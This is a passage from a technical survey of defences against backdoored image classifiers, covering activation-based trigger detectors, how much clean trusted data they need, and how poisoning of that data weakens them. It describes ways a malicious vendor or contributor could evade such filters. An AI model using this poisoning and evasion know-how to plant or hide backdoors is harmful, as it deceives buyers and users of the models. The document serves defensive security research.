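Researchers designed the earliest of these activation-based detectors for adversarial examples, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, started from the hypothesis that adversarial examples produce different patterns of activation in a network's later layers from those that natural images produce. Their detector works in three steps:

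1. Record the activations of a late layer for the input.
2. Compare each activation with one or more thresholds and keep only the result, a code of zeros and ones or of four levels.
3. Give the code to an RBF-SVM, which labels the input natural or adversarial.

The rounding in the second step makes the detector harder to attack. An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by making many small changes and following the ones that help, but a small change to an activation leaves its rounded value the same most of the time. A narrow RBF kernel also makes attacks harder, because the score hardly changes until the code is very close to one the SVM accepts.

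Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Depending on the attack, 7–22% of the altered images fooled both on CIFAR-10, and 13–45% did on ImageNet. They then added a second rule, which rejects an image if the network is nearly as confident in its second choice of label as in its first. This lowered the ranges to 3–10% on CIFAR-10 and 2–23% on ImageNet, but it also rejected about 7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 11% of unaltered ImageNet ones.

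SafetyNet does not transfer easily to backdoors, for two reasons. First, its SVM trains on adversarial examples as well as natural ones. A defender with a copy of the network can generate adversarial examples, but can't generate triggered inputs without knowing the trigger. Second, Lu and colleagues suggest that their results arise because adversarial examples fall in regions of the input space with few or no training examples, where the network's activations are therefore odd. A backdoored network was trained on triggered inputs, so there is less reason to expect its activations on them to be odd.

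### Neural Reject and Deep Neural Rejection

Neural Reject, which Marco Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no examples of attacks. It trains one RBF-SVM per class on the activations of legitimate images at the end of the network. The system gives an input the label of the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if that score does not exceed a threshold θ. An input far from all the support vectors has kernel values close to zero, so its score for each class approaches that SVM's constant term. Setting θ above these constants ensures that the system rejects such an input.

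Checking only the last layer can miss adversarial examples that look odd in the middle of a network but are indistinguishable from the target class by the end. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, therefore trained a separate RBF-SVM on each of three layers. For ten classes, the three SVMs give 30 scores for each input. A fourth RBF-SVM, the combiner, turns these into a final score for each class, and the system applies the threshold to the final scores. To avoid overfitting, they trained the combiner on scores for images that were not used to train the other SVMs.

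Sotgiu and colleagues ran both versions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images to train the SVMs and 1,000 to test them, and averaged the results over five runs. As the attacker's changes grew, both systems at first rejected more of the altered images, which had moved away from the legitimate data. With larger changes, the images moved among the examples of another class, and both systems began to accept them. Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than Neural Reject, mostly because it labelled more of the accepted images correctly. The researchers left attacks on the training data to future work, so the experiment doesn't test either system against backdoors.

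With θ set to reject 10% of unaltered images, nearly all rejections would be false alarms when attacks are rare, as with the 2017 trees.

The computation required is another obstacle, because the system has to compare each input with every support vector. Deep Neural Rejection used 25,555 of them on CIFAR-10. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) replaced the SVMs with small RBF networks. An SVM picks its support vectors from the training images and uses one width for all of them, whereas an RBF network learns where to put a fixed number of reference points and how wide to make each one. This cut the reference points for Deep Neural Rejection on CIFAR-10 to about 1,000, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. For Neural Reject on MNIST, ten reference points did as well as 736 support vectors. FADER was also a defence against adversarial examples.

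### Fu and colleagues' detector

*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) presents a detection method designed for backdoors. The method divides the purchased network into an early part, which extracts features from the image, and a late part, which turns the features into a label. The defender runs a trusted dataset through the early part and trains two detectors on the resulting features.

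The first detector looks for unusual features. It reduces each image's features to three measures of their overall size: the sum of their absolute values, their straight-line length and the largest single value. For each class, it then applies the local outlier factor, which compares the density of known examples around a new point with the density around that point's nearest neighbours. A point is an outlier if the density around it is much lower. The detector treats an input as unusual only if it is an outlier for every class, the same rule that the 2017 filter used.

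The second detector checks for an unusual mapping from features to label. The defender trains a small neural network, as a new version of the classifier's late part, on the trusted features and their correct labels. The detector flags an input if the new part and the original give it different labels. The filter rejects any input that either detector flags.

Fu and colleagues tested eleven backdoored networks on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, German road signs and faces from YouTube. Six of the results follow.

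| Trigger | Dataset | Detection rate, unusual features only | Detection rate, new late part only | Detection rate, both | False positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of pixels | MNIST | 0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 3.1% |
| Background pattern | MNIST | 65.7% | 82.5% | 91.0% | 10.7% |
| Square in varying positions | Road signs | 99.5% | 97.4% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Photographic filter over the whole image | Road signs | 1.9% | 19.3% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
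| Box and circle together | CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.9% | 9.0% |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 11.6% |

On its own, the local outlier factor missed at least 94.6% of triggered inputs in seven of the eleven networks. The detector discards most of the information in the activations, so this result does not show that distance between activations is a poor way to detect triggers. Two images can activate quite different features to the same overall degree and get the same three numbers. The researchers also tested a detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues, which measures how far an input's activations lie from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. On the first MNIST trigger in the table, Lee's detector caught 91.6% of triggered inputs, while the local outlier factor caught none. Lee's detector also rejected 12.3% of legitimate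 digits, while the local outlier factor rejected none, so part of the difference comes from a stricter threshold. Lee's detector failed on all three road-sign networks.

The combined filter caught at least 89.6% of triggered inputs in ten of the eleven cases. The exception was a trigger that applies a photographic filter, which changes the colours of the whole sign. Adding random noise to copies of the trusted images and retraining both detectors with them reduced the attack success rate for that trigger from 69.6% to 7.75%. In a separate test with CIFAR-10, where the trigger was one altered pixel in each corner of the image, the anomaly filter reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 4%. This is good evidence that activations can reveal triggers that pixel distance would miss.

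The combined filter had a false positive rate between 3% and 12% across the eleven networks. Nearly all of the false positives came from the new late part, since the local outlier factor never rejected more than 0.5% of legitimate inputs. Like the 2017 trees, the new late part made mistakes of its own, which the filter flagged as signs of an attack.

### TED and TED++

More recent detectors follow an input through the whole network. Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), from 2024, checks whether the input resembles its predicted class throughout. At each layer, it sorts the trusted samples by how close their activations are to the input's and records the rank of the first one from the predicted class. For a legitimate 7, the nearest sample should be another 7 at almost every layer, so its ranks stay low. A 4 whose trigger makes the network label it "7" should start out among the 4s and move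 to the 7s later, so its ranks will be high in the early or middle layers.

Ranks have a weakness, as Le and colleagues point out. A triggered input can drift a long way from all the legitimate data and still have a sample of the predicted class as its nearest neighbour. TED then gives it the best possible rank. The fewer trusted samples there are, the more often this happens. Their successor, TED++, adds a limit on distance. It treats the activations of each class as lying on a curved surface and draws a tube around the surface. To prepare the detector, the defender calculates the ranks of the trusted samples at every layer and uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the few main patterns in these sequences. The filter then screens each input as follows:

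1. Run the network on the input and note the predicted class.
2. At each layer, find the trusted sample of that class whose activations are closest to the input's.
3. If the distance is greater than the radius of the tube at that layer, give the input the worst possible rank. Otherwise, give it the same rank as TED would.
4. Try to reconstruct the input's sequence of ranks from the main patterns. If the error is above a threshold, reject the input.

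The tube's radius is larger where the activations of trusted samples near the input are more spread out. With five samples per class, TED++ takes the three nearest to the input in each class and uses the largest distance between any two of the same class as the radius.

Le and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter would score 1. With five trusted samples per class, TED++ averaged 0.97 over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.83 for TED, and 0.96 compared with 0.91 on German road signs. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it averaged 0.89 over four attacks, compared with 0.69 for TED. However, TED did better against the blended picture attack on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.92 for TED++.

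An AUROC of 0.97 is a poor guide to the false positive rate, and the tests were probably too small to measure that rate well. All nine CIFAR-10 AUROCs for TED++ are multiples of 0.0004, as they would be if each test compared 50 triggered images with 50 legitimate ones. In that case, the lowest nonzero false positive rate a test could show is 2%, which is still far too high for a filter that rarely receives triggered images. The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine missed triggers and false alarms at one threshold. The F1 score for an attack called TaCT matches a filter that caught all 50 triggered images and rejected five of the 50 legitimate ones. The AUROC for the same attack was 1, so the filter's scores separated the two groups completely, but a threshold set from a few trusted samples apparently still rejected 10% of legitimate images.

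### Activations that the attacker trained

All of these detectors, from SafetyNet to TED++, read the activations of the network they protect. If the network came from a malicious vendor, the vendor determined those activations in training. Whatever formula it uses, a filter that reads only activations gives the same score to two inputs with the same activations. If the vendor could make triggered images produce the same activations as legitimate images of the target class at every layer the filter reads, the filter could not distinguish them.

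Something close to this happened in two of the networks that Fu and colleagues tested, both on CIFAR-10. Each backdoor responded only when both shapes in its two-shape trigger were present. The defender had trained the new late part only on clean data, yet it agreed with the backdoored network on more than 94% of triggered images. The attacker's early layers had evidently given those images features that even a classifier trained on clean data assigned to the target class. The filter still caught nearly all of them, because their features were unusual in overall size. The backdoor did not need features of unusual size, however, and a vendor who knew that the filter measured size would have had a reason to avoid them.

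TED++ did well in its published tests, but none of them used an attack designed to evade it. In four of the nine attacks, the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. On CIFAR-10, TED++ averaged 0.96 against those four and 0.97 against the five that only poison the data, so control of training gave the attacker almost no advantage. Tajalli and colleagues found the largest trace of all in an attack that edits the network's weights directly. It scored 15.2 on CIFAR-10 on their measure of separation in the last hidden layer, against about 2 for the patch, but it was not designed to evade that measure either. Le and colleagues tested two attacks designed to make triggered and clean activations hard to tell apart, and TED++ scored 0.996 and 0.93 against them, but neither attack targeted TED++ itself. Their claim that a poisoned input's path through the network "inherently differs"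 from a clean one's is therefore a hypothesis about attacks that nobody had yet tried.

Earlier detectors give reason for caution. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *TED-LaST* that attackers who know how a detector works have defeated some of these designs, including TED. The team, which includes several of TED's developers, proposed a strengthened version in response.

The problem is less severe when the attacker is a malicious contributor, who can influence the activations only through the poisoned samples.

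A buyer could avoid relying on activations that the vendor controls by measuring distance in a different network, such as one that the buyer trained or obtained from an unrelated source. But that network has no backdoor, so a yellow square on a stop sign may register as just another small variation, as it does when distance is measured in pixels. The suspect network magnifies the trigger because it contains the backdoor, so its activations are the most likely to reveal an attack, but the attacker was able to shape them.

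## What the trusted dataset is used for and how large it must be

The filters described so far need very different amounts of clean data. Liu and colleagues trained the 2017 filter on 60,000 images of digits, while TED++ can run on 50 photographs. A trusted dataset has four possible uses, and a filter that needs little data for one may need a lot for another.

### Four uses

The most obvious use of trusted data is to train the detector to recognise legitimate inputs. Without clean examples, a defender has to fit the detector to data that may contain triggers. Chen and colleagues report that one general poisoning defence based on outlier detection becomes much less effective without a clean dataset to train on.

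Some detectors, including the 2017 filter, also need the correct label of each trusted sample. Without labels, TED++ cannot check whether an input's nearest neighbours belong to the predicted class. A defender with clean but unlabelled images could label them with the suspect network. Clean images contain no trigger, so these labels should be about as accurate as the network's usual predictions. For the MNIST networks of Liu and colleagues, about 2% of the labels would be wrong. The backdoored networks that Le and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet classify only 56–59% of clean images correctly, so more than 40% of the labels would be wrong.

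A trusted dataset may also lack some classes. If the network gives an input a label for which TED++ has no trusted samples, Le and colleagues use the most probable label that does have them. With 40% of the classes missing, the average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on German road signs.

The trusted dataset is also used to set the rejection threshold, because the defender needs the scores of clean inputs to decide which scores are too high. Without them, the defender has to take a threshold from someone else's experiments, and it may not suit the new data. Even a method designed to avoid trusted data can have this problem. Chen and colleagues search a training set for poison, and one of their tests measures how clearly the activations for each label split into two clusters. Ideally, they would use a clean dataset to estimate the score expected from clean data.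 Without one, they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on the three datasets they tried.

The defender also needs clean samples to measure the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 test digits for this. These samples should not be used to build the filter, because a filter usually rejects a smaller share of the samples it was built from than of new ones. A defender with no samples to spare could deploy the filter and measure the share of inputs it rejects. If triggered inputs are rare, this share is a fair estimate of the false positive rate, because nearly all rejections are false positives. But the defender would then discover that a filter is too strict only after it had rejected inputs from legitimate users.

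Measuring the detection rate requires triggered inputs, so a clean dataset of any size is not enough. A defender can invent triggers, train a network to respond to them and count how many triggered inputs the filter catches, but the result may not hold for the attacker's trigger.

### The objection to the 2017 defences

In 2018, Chen and colleagues objected that all three defences proposed by Liu and colleagues need a large dataset that the defender can verify as legitimate, which they put at 10,000 to 60,000 samples for MNIST. The low end fits retraining, but the filter used all 60,000 training digits, plus another 10,000 to measure false positives. The filter might have worked with fewer training digits, but Liu and colleagues did not report testing this.

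Chen and colleagues had a reason to stress this cost, because they were presenting a method that needs no trusted data. Still, the figures are accurate, and the cost includes verifying the data as well as collecting it. They note, about a later defence that prunes the network, that the expense of verification may make a trusted dataset hard to obtain.

### Why buy a classifier at all?

The defence is circular because it requires data that would leave the buyer little need to buy a network. Liu and colleagues used the same 60,000 labelled digits to train an honest network that was slightly more accurate than the backdoored ones. A buyer with those digits could do the same and avoid the risk of a backdoor from the vendor.

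Liu and colleagues justify buying a network anyway because training takes so much computation. Their example is ResNet, a large image-recognition network that took a few weeks to train on ImageNet with a state-of-the-art graphics processor. A buyer might have plenty of data but lack the computing power or expertise. This justification is reasonable for large networks, provided that the filter takes much less computation to train than the network. It is weaker for the MNIST experiment, where the network had only one hidden layer and the filter required ten classifiers.

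*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Class Difference in Deep Neural Networks* (Kwon, 2020) proposes a filter that, as Guo and colleagues describe it, uses clean data to train a second network from scratch. The defender runs both networks on each input and rejects the input if their labels differ. If the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, the second network should still label the sign "stop", because it was not trained on the trigger, while the backdoored network labels it "speed limit". The method requires no assumptions about the trigger's size, shape or position, and the two networks can have different architectures. On Fashion-MNIST, the filter had a detection rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 19%.

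This system accepts a label only when the second network gives the same one. The defender could therefore get the same labels from the second network alone, and a backdoor in the purchased network would do no harm. The purchased network serves only as a check, which may make the accepted labels more reliable but causes the system to reject some inputs.

Using the second network only as a check would make sense if it could be much less accurate than the purchased one. But its mistakes then become false positives. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two networks' error rates on legitimate inputs. The networks disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, and they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So

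|e₁ − e₂| ≤ false positive rate ≤ e₁ + e₂

Suppose the purchased network has an error rate of 5%. For the filter to have a false positive rate of 1%, the second network's error rate would have to be between 4% and 6%. It would therefore have to be about as accurate as the purchased network and make most of the same mistakes. Guo and colleagues write more generally that the second model's performance limits that of the whole system. Despite this limitation, *Detecting Textual Backdoor Attacks via Class Difference for Text Classification System* (Kwon and Lee, 2025) extended the approach to text.

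### Filters that need less data

The circularity argument is weaker against later filters, because they need far less data than it takes to train a good classifier. *CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence for a buyer who has the network's weights and a small set of clean, unlabelled images. The defence used 500 images for MNIST digits, 430 for German road signs and 2,622 for a dataset of faces from 2,622 people, which was about 1% of the training data for the digits and signs and 0.1% for the faces.

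CLEANN divides each image into small square patches and converts each patch into frequencies, which separate broad shading from fine detail. It builds a dictionary of 1,000 patches in this form from the clean images. It then reconstructs each patch of a new image as closely as it can from five dictionary entries. If the error is large, CLEANN treats the patch as suspicious and suppresses it before the image reaches the network. It uses a second dictionary to check the activations in the network's next-to-last layer in a similar way.

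Dividing images into patches yields more samples from a small dataset. An MNIST image contains 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so 500 images provide 24,500 patches, although patches from the same image are not independent.

Javaheripi and colleagues tested CLEANN on five combinations of dataset and trigger. The attack success rate fell to 0% in four of them and to 1.7% in the fifth, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2 percentage points. They chose settings that kept this accuracy high, which is hard without labels because measuring accuracy requires them. A buyer with unlabelled images could instead check how often the defence changes the network's prediction.

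TED++ needs labeled images, but even fewer of them. Its average AUROC over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 with 20 samples per class and 0.95 with two. On German road signs, the same reduction lowered the average from 0.98 to 0.88.

| Filter | Clean samples | Labels | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 filter | 60,000 to train it on MNIST, plus 10,000 to measure false positives | Yes | None |
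| CLEANN | 500 for MNIST, 430 for German road signs, 2,622 for faces | No | Weights and activations |
| TED++ | At least two per class. The main tests used five, or 50 for CIFAR-10, 215 for German road signs and 1,000 for TinyImageNet | Yes | Activations at every layer |

Later filters need less trusted data in large part because they use the suspect network. The 2017 filter had to learn from scratch how handwritten digits vary. TED++ starts from features that the network learned from its full training set, and so does the part of CLEANN that reads activations. The circularity argument is weak against such filters, since nobody could train an accurate ten-class photo classifier on 50 photographs. However, the defender depends on activations that the attacker may have shaped.

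A filter can also reduce the amount of trusted data it needs by using only the network's outputs. STRIP, another method that Guo and colleagues review, blends each input with clean images and rejects it if the network's prediction remains unusually certain. It worked well with 100 clean images in its original tests, but its average AUROC was only 0.69 when Le and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10.

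### How many samples a threshold needs

AUROC depends only on how a filter ranks inputs, not on any threshold. The TED++ results therefore show that a few labelled samples per class can be enough to fit a detector to normal inputs, but not that the same samples are enough to set a threshold or measure the false positive rate.

Suppose a defender scores n clean samples that played no part in building the detector, and rejects any input that scores higher than all of them. If a new legitimate input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks highest, so that the filter rejects it, is

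1/(n + 1)

The lowest false positive rate that the defender can certify from the ranking alone is about 2% with 50 trusted samples and 0.2% with 500. Certifying 0.1%, roughly what a filter needs when one input in 1,000 is triggered, takes 999 samples. The defender could raise the threshold above the highest clean score, but couldn't tell from the ranking how far the false positive rate would fall.

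Even 999 samples guarantee a false positive rate of 0.1% only on average across possible draws. If a draw happens to contain no unusually high scores, the threshold will be too low. With n samples, the chance that the actual false positive rate exceeds f is (1 − f)^n, so with 999 samples there is a 37% chance that it exceeds 0.1%. The defender needs 2,995 samples to be 95% sure that it does not.

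The same formula applies to measuring a filter's false positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in a test on n clean inputs is (1 − f)^n. With 50 inputs and a rate of 5.8%, that chance is 5%, so a filter with no false alarms on 50 inputs could have a false positive rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 digits, enough to measure the tree filter's 12.2% rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

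A defender could try to use fewer samples by assuming that the scores follow a known curve. In a normal distribution, about 0.1% of scores lie more than 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, and 50 samples are enough to roughly estimate the mean and standard deviation. But the false positive rate then depends on the shape of the curve's tail, where the defender has no data.

Javaheripi and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. With N clean samples of d measurements each, the probability that a new legitimate sample lies beyond a threshold ε² is at most

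d(N² − 1 + Nε²) / (N²ε²)

The threshold is a squared distance from the mean, scaled by how much the measurements normally vary. The bound never falls below d/N, however high the defender sets the threshold. With a single measurement, that is 1/N, almost the same limit as for a ranking. The bound is also very conservative. Even with unlimited data, guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% on a single measurement would take a threshold of about 32 standard deviations, and many triggers might not shift the measurement that far.

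Le and colleagues set the threshold for TED++ on the same trusted samples they had used to find the main patterns in the ranks. These patterns fit those samples better than new ones, so the threshold will tend to be too strict. This may be why TED++ apparently rejected 10% of legitimate images in the TaCT test.

The defender does not need labels to set a threshold for TED++ or to measure its false positive rate. They could label five images per class by hand and use 3,000 unlabelled images for the threshold. Someone would still have to make sure that all 3,000 were clean, and looking at them would not be enough, because some triggers are too faint to see.

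A filter with a low average false positive rate can also fail badly on one class. If a road sign makes up 0.1% of inputs, a filter could reject every example of it and still have an overall rate of about 0.1%. To certify a rate of 0.1% for each of the 43 German road signs separately, a defender would need 999 images of each, or about 43,000 in total. That is roughly the size of the dataset's training set, so the circularity argument would again apply to a defender with this requirement.

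### How common the assumption is

Researchers rarely have to collect trusted data themselves, because standard benchmarks include it. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the 183 defences in their review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which each include 10,000 labelled test images.

In their review, Abad and colleagues assume a clean holdout set, as is standard, but criticise the many methods that need clean training data. They consider that requirement unrealistic when large numbers of people download models from repositories such as Hugging Face. The training data are the examples the network learned from, whereas a holdout set consists of other samples. Abad and colleagues recommend replacing the training examples with different samples from the same distribution. A buyer who does this no longer needs the vendor's training data but still has to find a clean source.

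According to the review, defenses also commonly need auxiliary models. This may be unrealistic for large models or datasets because defenders often have to train the auxiliary models from scratch. The second network in Kwon's filter is an example of an auxiliary model.

Many papers omit the drawbacks of a defence for legitimate users. Papers reported accuracy on clean inputs for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences. Most did not discuss what happens when the defence protects a network that has no backdoor, which would be the situation of an honest vendor's customers.

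### Clean data from the wrong distribution

Clean samples from the same distribution as future inputs can be hard to find, and a mismatch may go unnoticed. Suppose the buyer of a road-sign network builds a filter from clean daytime photographs and sets its false positive rate at 1%. If 20% of clean inputs arrive at night and the filter rejects half of those, the actual rate is 10.8%. The buyer will still measure 1% if the test photographs were also taken in daytime. The 1/(n + 1) formula doesn't prevent this error, because it holds only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted samples.

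Trusted data that vary too much can cause the filter to miss triggers. If the buyer collects photographs from many countries, including signs with graffiti and old stickers, the filter may treat a yellow square on a stop sign as normal. The false positive rate would stay low, so the buyer would have no warning of the problem.

A trusted dataset from the right source may still be unrepresentative if it is too small. When Liu and colleagues retrained their networks, even the one without a backdoor became less accurate. They suggested that the retraining data, a fifth of the MNIST training set, might not represent the full distribution very well.

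Javaheripi and colleagues propose that buyers look for clean data online, such as faces generated by neural networks. But their experiments used clean images from the official test sets, so the results don't show how well CLEANN would work with generated faces. If generated faces differ from photographs in fine detail, a dictionary built from them might reconstruct real faces badly, and CLEANN might then flag parts of the real faces as suspicious.

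Inputs a system receives in use come from the right distribution by definition, but the attacker can submit some of them. Photographs the buyer takes under supervision are easier to trust, but they may be less like the ones the system will handle.

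## Crowdsourced data: what contamination does to the filter

Many datasets come from people the trainer has never met. Chen and colleagues mention labels bought through Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks), Yelp reviews, tweets, and customer records such as satisfaction ratings, purchases and web traffic. A defender who needs trusted data for such a task would naturally sample the same material, since it comes from the right distribution, but the attacker may be one of the contributors. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that when a system learns from its users' data, an attacker can add malicious data just by opening an account.

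### Why no part of the data is certainly clean

The defender could take a small random sample and hope that it contains no poison. If the contamination rate is e, a sample of m items is clean with probability

(1 − e)^m

If 1% of the images are contaminated, a sample of 50 has no contaminated images 61% of the time, and a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time. Certifying a false positive rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images. If 0.1% of the images are contaminated, a sample of that size is clean only 5% of the time.

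A single poisoned item in the trusted set can make a detector miss most of the poisoned data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that searches training data for poison using 100 supposedly clean CIFAR-10 images. The detector found 99.95% of the poisoned samples when all 100 images were clean and 3.11% when one was poisoned. Other defences degrade more slowly. With Neural Cleanse, 30 poisoned images in a trusted set of 1,000 raised the attack success rate after repair from 19% to 63%.

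The alternative is to check every item, which costs money each time. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, consider crowdsourced datasets of around a billion items impractical to clean or monitor. At one second per item, a billion items would take one person almost 32 years without a break. A filter needs far fewer checked items. One person could check 3,000 images in 50 hours at a minute each, but would have to start again whenever the legitimate data changed.

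Manual inspection is unreliable as well as costly. Zeng and colleagues compared how well people and software could pick a clean subset out of a poisoned CIFAR-10. People did well when the attacker had changed the labels, though they still missed many poisoned images. When the labels were correct and the attacker had made only small changes to the images, people did about as well as random selection.

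Paying several workers to label each item protects only the labels. Suppose that 10% of workers are dishonest and agree among themselves on the wrong label. If three workers chosen at random vote on each item, the dishonest ones form a majority on about 2.8% of items, and labeling costs three times as much. Voting doesn't reveal a trigger in an image that a contributor uploaded. It also doesn't help with labels that other workers can't verify, such as whether a customer was satisfied.

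### Printed 4s in the filter's training data

The 2017 filter passes an input if any of its one-vs-rest classifiers accepts it. Liu and colleagues trained those classifiers only on legitimate digits, so the following example is hypothetical.

The paper's first backdoored network learned to label printed 4s as "0" from 864 examples. Suppose the same 864 images, also labelled "0", get into the filter's training data. This would happen automatically if a trainer used one crowdsourced dataset for both the network and the filter. The printed 4s make up only 1.4% of the enlarged dataset of 60,864 images. But MNIST has 5,923 training images of 0, so the printed 4s make up 12.7% of the examples from which the "0" classifier learns what to accept. The other nine classifiers learn to reject printed 4s, but the filter passes any input that at least one classifier accepts.

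The decision trees originally had a false positive rate of 12.2% on new handwritten digits, even though they had trained on all ten classes. If contamination added printed 4s to their training data, the filter might reject about 12% of new printed 4s, compared with 99.8% before. It could reject even fewer, since printed digits probably vary less than handwriting.

Linear SVMs might resist contamination better. The "0" SVM would have to separate handwritten 0s and printed 4s from handwritten 4s with a single flat boundary, and it might end up misclassifying many of the 864. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can accept two separate regions, so it would not have this difficulty.

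Testing the filter on clean digits would probably not reveal that it accepts digits carrying the trigger, because its false positive rate would hardly change.

The same number of poisoned samples does more damage when there are more classes. If a dataset has K equally large classes and the attacker puts all the poison in one of them, the contamination rate within that class is

K·e / (1 + (K − 1)·e)

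If 1.4% of all examples come from the attacker, they make up about 13% of the targeted class when there are ten classes and 59% when there are 100. With 100 classes, a classifier for the targeted class would therefore learn mostly from the attacker's examples.

An attacker can disable the filter without controlling the labels. If an honest worker labels the printed 4s "4", the "4" classifier learns to accept them, and the filter passes them just as it would if they had been labelled "0". These correctly labelled samples would not teach a network to misclassify printed 4s, but a malicious vendor who had already sold the buyer a backdoored network would only need to get them into the filter's training data. An inspector would find no labelling mistakes.

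The defender could make the trees less sensitive to small groups of samples, for example by requiring every box to contain at least 2,000 training examples. Then 864 printed 4s could not form a positive box by themselves, because a positive box needs a majority of positive examples. However, the filter would also reject more legitimate digits, such as those in a handwriting style that only a few hundred people used, because nothing in the data distinguishes a rare legitimate group from a poisoned one of the same size.

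### How far poison moves a centre

The simplest distance-based filter calculates the average of the trusted samples and rejects inputs that are too far from it. Call the true centre of the legitimate data μ, and suppose that a share e of the trusted samples are triggered and lie at a point z. The defender's estimate of the centre is then

(1 − e)·μ + e·z = μ + e·(z − μ)

The centre therefore moves a share e of the way towards the triggered samples. If z was originally a distance D from the centre, it is now at (1 − e)·D. The average squared distance of legitimate samples from the centre also grows, from R² to R² + e²D². As an example, take R = 10 and D = 15:

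| Contamination rate | Centre moves by | Distance from the centre to a triggered input | Typical distance from the centre to a legitimate input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 14.85 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

At 1% the filter works almost as before. At 30% a triggered input is closer to the centre than a typical legitimate one, and no threshold on distance can catch it without rejecting a large share of legitimate inputs. The two distances are equal when

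e = (1 − R²/D²) / 2

This gives 28% in the example and approaches 50% for triggers that lie much further away.

The attacker can move the centre further by submitting samples that lie beyond the trigger in the same direction. To move it by 4.5 with a contamination rate of 1%, the samples would have to lie 450 from the true centre. This is impossible on raw MNIST pixels, because two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be at most 28 apart.

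A small amount of contamination does more harm by shifting the threshold than by shifting the centre. Suppose the defender sets the threshold to reject the 0.1% of trusted samples with the highest scores, and 1% of the trusted samples are triggered and score higher than all the others. The threshold then falls above nine tenths of the triggered samples, so the filter will detect only about 10% of new triggered inputs. If the defender instead rejected the top 5%, the filter would detect nearly all triggered inputs and reject about 4% of legitimate ones. Using the trusted data to set a very low false positive rate therefore makes the filter easy to poison. If the defender rejects only inputs that score higher than every trusted sample, one triggered sample is enough to set the threshold too high.

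Filters that look for the nearest trusted sample have a similar weakness. If one of the five trusted "speed limit" signs for TED++ were really a stop sign with a yellow sticker, it would probably be the nearest neighbour of a new stop sign with the same sticker at many layers. The filter would treat this as evidence that the "speed limit" label was right.

Some detectors update their centre as new data arrive, so an attacker can move it in small steps with samples that the detector accepts. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, tested this with real network traffic and examples from 20 classes of network attack. To make the detector accept a malicious example as harmless, the attacker had to overwrite a number of points equal to 0–35% of the initial training data.

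### True centres and poisoned centres

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much weaker a defence becomes when it has to estimate class centres from poisoned data. Their defence cleans a two-class training set before an SVM is trained on it. It removes any sample that lies outside a sphere around the centre of its class, or too far from that centre along the line between the two centres. They tested it with the true class centres, which a defender could not know in practice, and with centres calculated from the poisoned data.

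The attacker in these experiments wanted to make the SVM less accurate in general, not to plant a backdoor. Two of the datasets were MNIST-1-7, which contains 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish, which contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Without poison, the error rate on each was about 1%.

When the filter used the true centres, the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues tried never raised the error rate above 4% on either dataset, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. For any attack, they calculated upper limits on the error rate of 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. These limits are approximate because they assume that errors on the training data are close to errors on new data, and that removing outliers does not change the clean data much. When the filter used centres estimated from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison raised the error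 rate to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish.

The successful attack on MNIST-1-7 put almost all the poison at a single point. The poison equalled 30% of the clean data, or about 23% of the combined dataset. When it is all placed in one of two classes of similar size, it makes up roughly 37.5% of that class and moves the class's centre roughly 37.5% of the way towards the poison. This shift also rotated the line between the two centres, which let the attacker place the poison on the far side of the opposite class without the defence removing it.

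Chen and colleagues summarise this result as showing that, without a trusted dataset, attacks become stronger when 30% or more of the data is poisoned. The original paper supports the general point but not the figure. Steinhardt and colleagues tested nothing above 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the whole, and did not identify 30% as a threshold. They could certify both datasets as resilient when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data, so the defence becomes unreliable somewhere between those levels. Chen and colleagues also call the method "potentially intractable" without trusted data. That is true of calculating the worst possible attack, but running the defence requires calculating only averages and distances.

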